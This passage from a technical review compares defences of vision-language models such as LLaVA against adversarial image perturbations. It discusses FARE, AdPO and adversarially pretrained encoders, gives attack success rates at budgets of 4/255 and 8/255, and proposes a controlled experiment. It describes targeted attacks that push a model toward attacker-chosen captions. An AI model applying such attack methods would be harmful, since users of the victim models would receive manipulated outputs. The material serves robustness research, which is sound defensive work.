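The clearest statement of the coverage claim is in *AdPO*, by Liu, Gui and colleagues (2025), a different group from the earlier teams led by a Liu. *AdPO* gives three reasons for training on untargeted perturbations. These perturbations require no labels or text encoder, they succeed reliably enough to supply bad examples throughout training, and their "broader attack capability" makes the model more resistant to various kinds of attack. The point about labels is true of FARE's formula, and the one about reliability is plausible because any wrong answer counts. For the third reason, *AdPO* cites a paper that proposes an attack on vision encoders and does not compare training methods.

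AdPO adapts preference optimization, a way of training language models to favour some answers over others. A small vision-language model describes the clean image x, which gives the preferred answer w, and the perturbed image z, which gives the rejected answer r. Let P be a probability under the current model and P₀ the same probability under the original one. One part of the loss is

−ln σ( 0.1 · [ ln(P(w|x)/P₀(w|x)) − ln(P(r|z)/P₀(r|z)) ] )

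where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This part falls as w becomes more likely for the clean image and r less likely for the perturbed one. The other part, −ln P(w|z), trains the model to describe the perturbed image as it described the clean one. Only the image encoder changes, and Liu and colleagues then moved it into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo.

AdPO computes the perturbed image z by maximizing ‖E(z) − E₀(x)‖², as FARE does, so any advantage over FARE must come from the rest of the training. On LLaVA, with training and attacks at 4/255, AdPO scored 47.8 on MS-COCO under attack and 109.2 on clean images, compared with 40.9 and 102.4 for FARE. TGA, a successor to TeCoA that also relies on class labels, scored 41.8 under attack.

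Liu and colleagues ran the targeted test with five target texts on 20 images each, again using 10,000 steps and a perturbation budget of 4/255. Every attack on the undefended model succeeded.

| Method | Class labels in training? | Successes in 100, trained at 2/255 | Successes in 100, trained at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | Yes | 6 | 0 |
| TGA | Yes | 5 | 0 |
| FARE | No | 3 | 0 |
| AdPO | No | 0 | 0 |

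The paper gives TeCoA's average as 4%, but its counts for the five texts add up to six successes. With the smaller training budget, the methods that don't use labels did a little better, though the counts are low. With the larger budget, all four methods stopped every attempt, so the model trained against class texts resisted targeted attacks as well as the others, as in the test by Schlarmann and colleagues. None of the four trained on targeted perturbations, so even a clear difference between them would have reflected the use of labels rather than targets.

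Liu and colleagues also report that AdPO's accuracy on VQAv2 stayed between 32.4% and 33.1% under three search algorithms, and suggest that its untargeted training examples may explain this. The result cannot confirm that explanation without a comparison model trained on targeted examples. It is also unclear what the three figures compare. They may describe three models trained with different algorithms, because the clean accuracy also varies, from 70.0% to 70.5%, and an attack used only for testing could not change it.

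### Attacks at twice the training budget

In June 2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with several encoders at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. The larger budget exceeds the one used to train the FARE and AdPO encoders. The FARE encoder in this study was a new version, trained at 4/255 for the higher image resolution that LLaVA uses.

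For their own models, Malik and colleagues chose AdvXLCLIP-L, an encoder the same size as CLIP's. Its developers had trained it on perturbed images on a much larger scale, with image-text pairs from the web. In the version called Align, Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA's adapter and language model with this encoder in the usual way. In Align+AT, they also perturbed the images during the last stage of training, using three PGD steps at 4/255 to raise the loss on the correct answer.

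The targeted test paired each of 25 MS-COCO photographs with three target captions, giving 75 attempts of 10,000 steps each for every model and budget. Malik and colleagues chart the success rates and describe them in the text. The rate approached 100% against the undefended LLaVA. The FARE-based model resisted some attacks at the smaller budget, but most succeeded at 8/255. Align and Align+AT resisted the attacks at both budgets and still captioned the photographs well.

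The table shows the study's results for untargeted attacks, averaged over two captioning datasets and four sets of questions. The attacked scores are for the strongest attack at 8/255, which tries several correct answers in turn.

| Model | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
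| Align | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
| Align+AT | 88.8 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |

Align lowers clean performance by about four CIDEr points on captions and under three percentage points of accuracy on questions, much less than FARE does. The additional adversarial stage reduces clean scores more. The paper's text gives Align+AT a clean caption score of 92.1, but its scores on the two datasets, 112.8 and 64.8, average 88.8, which is hardly better than FARE. The clean caption score therefore falls by seven points, while the score under attack rises by only two. The tradeoff is better on the questions, where clean accuracy falls by 2.5 points and accuracy under attack rises by 4.3. Both versions also kept most of CLIP's score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that are not in the picture. CLIP scored 86.4, FARE 77.1, Align 83.4 and Align+AT 84.8.

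FARE's results at 8/255 also show that a targeted attack with a strong enough search can reveal untargeted weaknesses that a shorter untargeted test misses. A single untargeted attack of 100 steps left the FARE-based model with a CIDEr score of 48.6 on MS-COCO, which looks fairly robust. Yet most of the targeted attacks succeeded. A caption chosen by the attacker has little in common with the correct one, so the same perturbations would also have been excellent untargeted attacks, but the 100-step search did not find them.

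### Target, scale or budget

The FARE encoder that failed at 8/255 also trained on untargeted perturbations, so the success of Align and Align+AT is not evidence for dropping the target. FARE is also the only one that used no text. AdvXLCLIP-L learned from perturbed images paired with texts, and Align+AT's extra perturbations depend on the correct answer. The coverage claim would suggest the opposite pattern, but this doesn't prove that texts help, since the models differ in several other ways.

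A larger training budget is also an unlikely cause. Two related encoders, AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G, were trained at 4/255, as FARE was, but kept caption scores of 32.9 and 34.4 under the strongest attack, compared with FARE's 13.0. The attack's budget does matter a great deal, however. FARE's training never included perturbations as large as 8/255, so its failure at that size does not mean that its search missed some kind of perturbation at 4/255.

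The gain most likely comes from the scale of adversarial pretraining. When Malik and colleagues let the encoder change during the adversarial stage, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1, so the robustness seems to come mainly from the earlier pretraining. When they kept ordinary CLIP as the encoder and trained the rest of LLaVA on untargeted perturbations, the clean caption score dropped from 100.3 to 54.8 and the model still collapsed under the strongest attack. Training on untargeted perturbations evidently gives little protection if the encoder is fragile.

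Measurements inside the models fit this explanation. Malik and colleagues compared the adapter's output for clean and perturbed images and found a cosine similarity of 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with Align+AT. An attacker who can barely change the language model's input has little chance of steering the model toward any target.

Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale pretraining has to include text, because a classifier trained adversarially on ImageNet alone did worse than FARE, with a caption score of 7.3 under attack. But that classifier is a smaller network and had no web-scale training, so its result cannot show what large-scale pretraining without text would achieve. FARE also differs from the other encoders in having to stay close to CLIP's original embedding. It is also unclear whether LLaVA's other parts had adapted to FARE. Malik and colleagues present their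 results as coming from standard LLaVA training, but also describe FARE as an encoder swapped into a finished model.

To isolate the effect of the target, researchers could train two encoders that differ only in the search for z. One would use FARE's search, which maximizes ‖E(z) − E₀(x)‖². The other would

minimize ‖E(z) − E₀(x′)‖²

for a randomly chosen picture x′. In both cases, training would then reduce ‖E(z) − E₀(x)‖², with the same images, budget and number of steps. FARE's search has a built-in advantage, because it looks directly for the perturbation with the largest training loss. The targeted search could do better only if FARE's kept missing the same weak directions, much as untargeted search missed some errors in the classifiers that Gowal and colleagues tested.

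Both encoders should then be tested against targeted and untargeted attacks at 4/255 and 8/255. The targets should include scenes that the victim model may describe in any wording. Exact texts alone would leave nothing to compare at 4/255, because every encoder trained at that budget in the two earlier studies stopped all attempts to obtain one. Separate runs could test the other explanations. Training FARE on web-scale images would show the effect of scale without text, and training it at 8/255 would show whether it failed at that budget only because its training perturbations were smaller.
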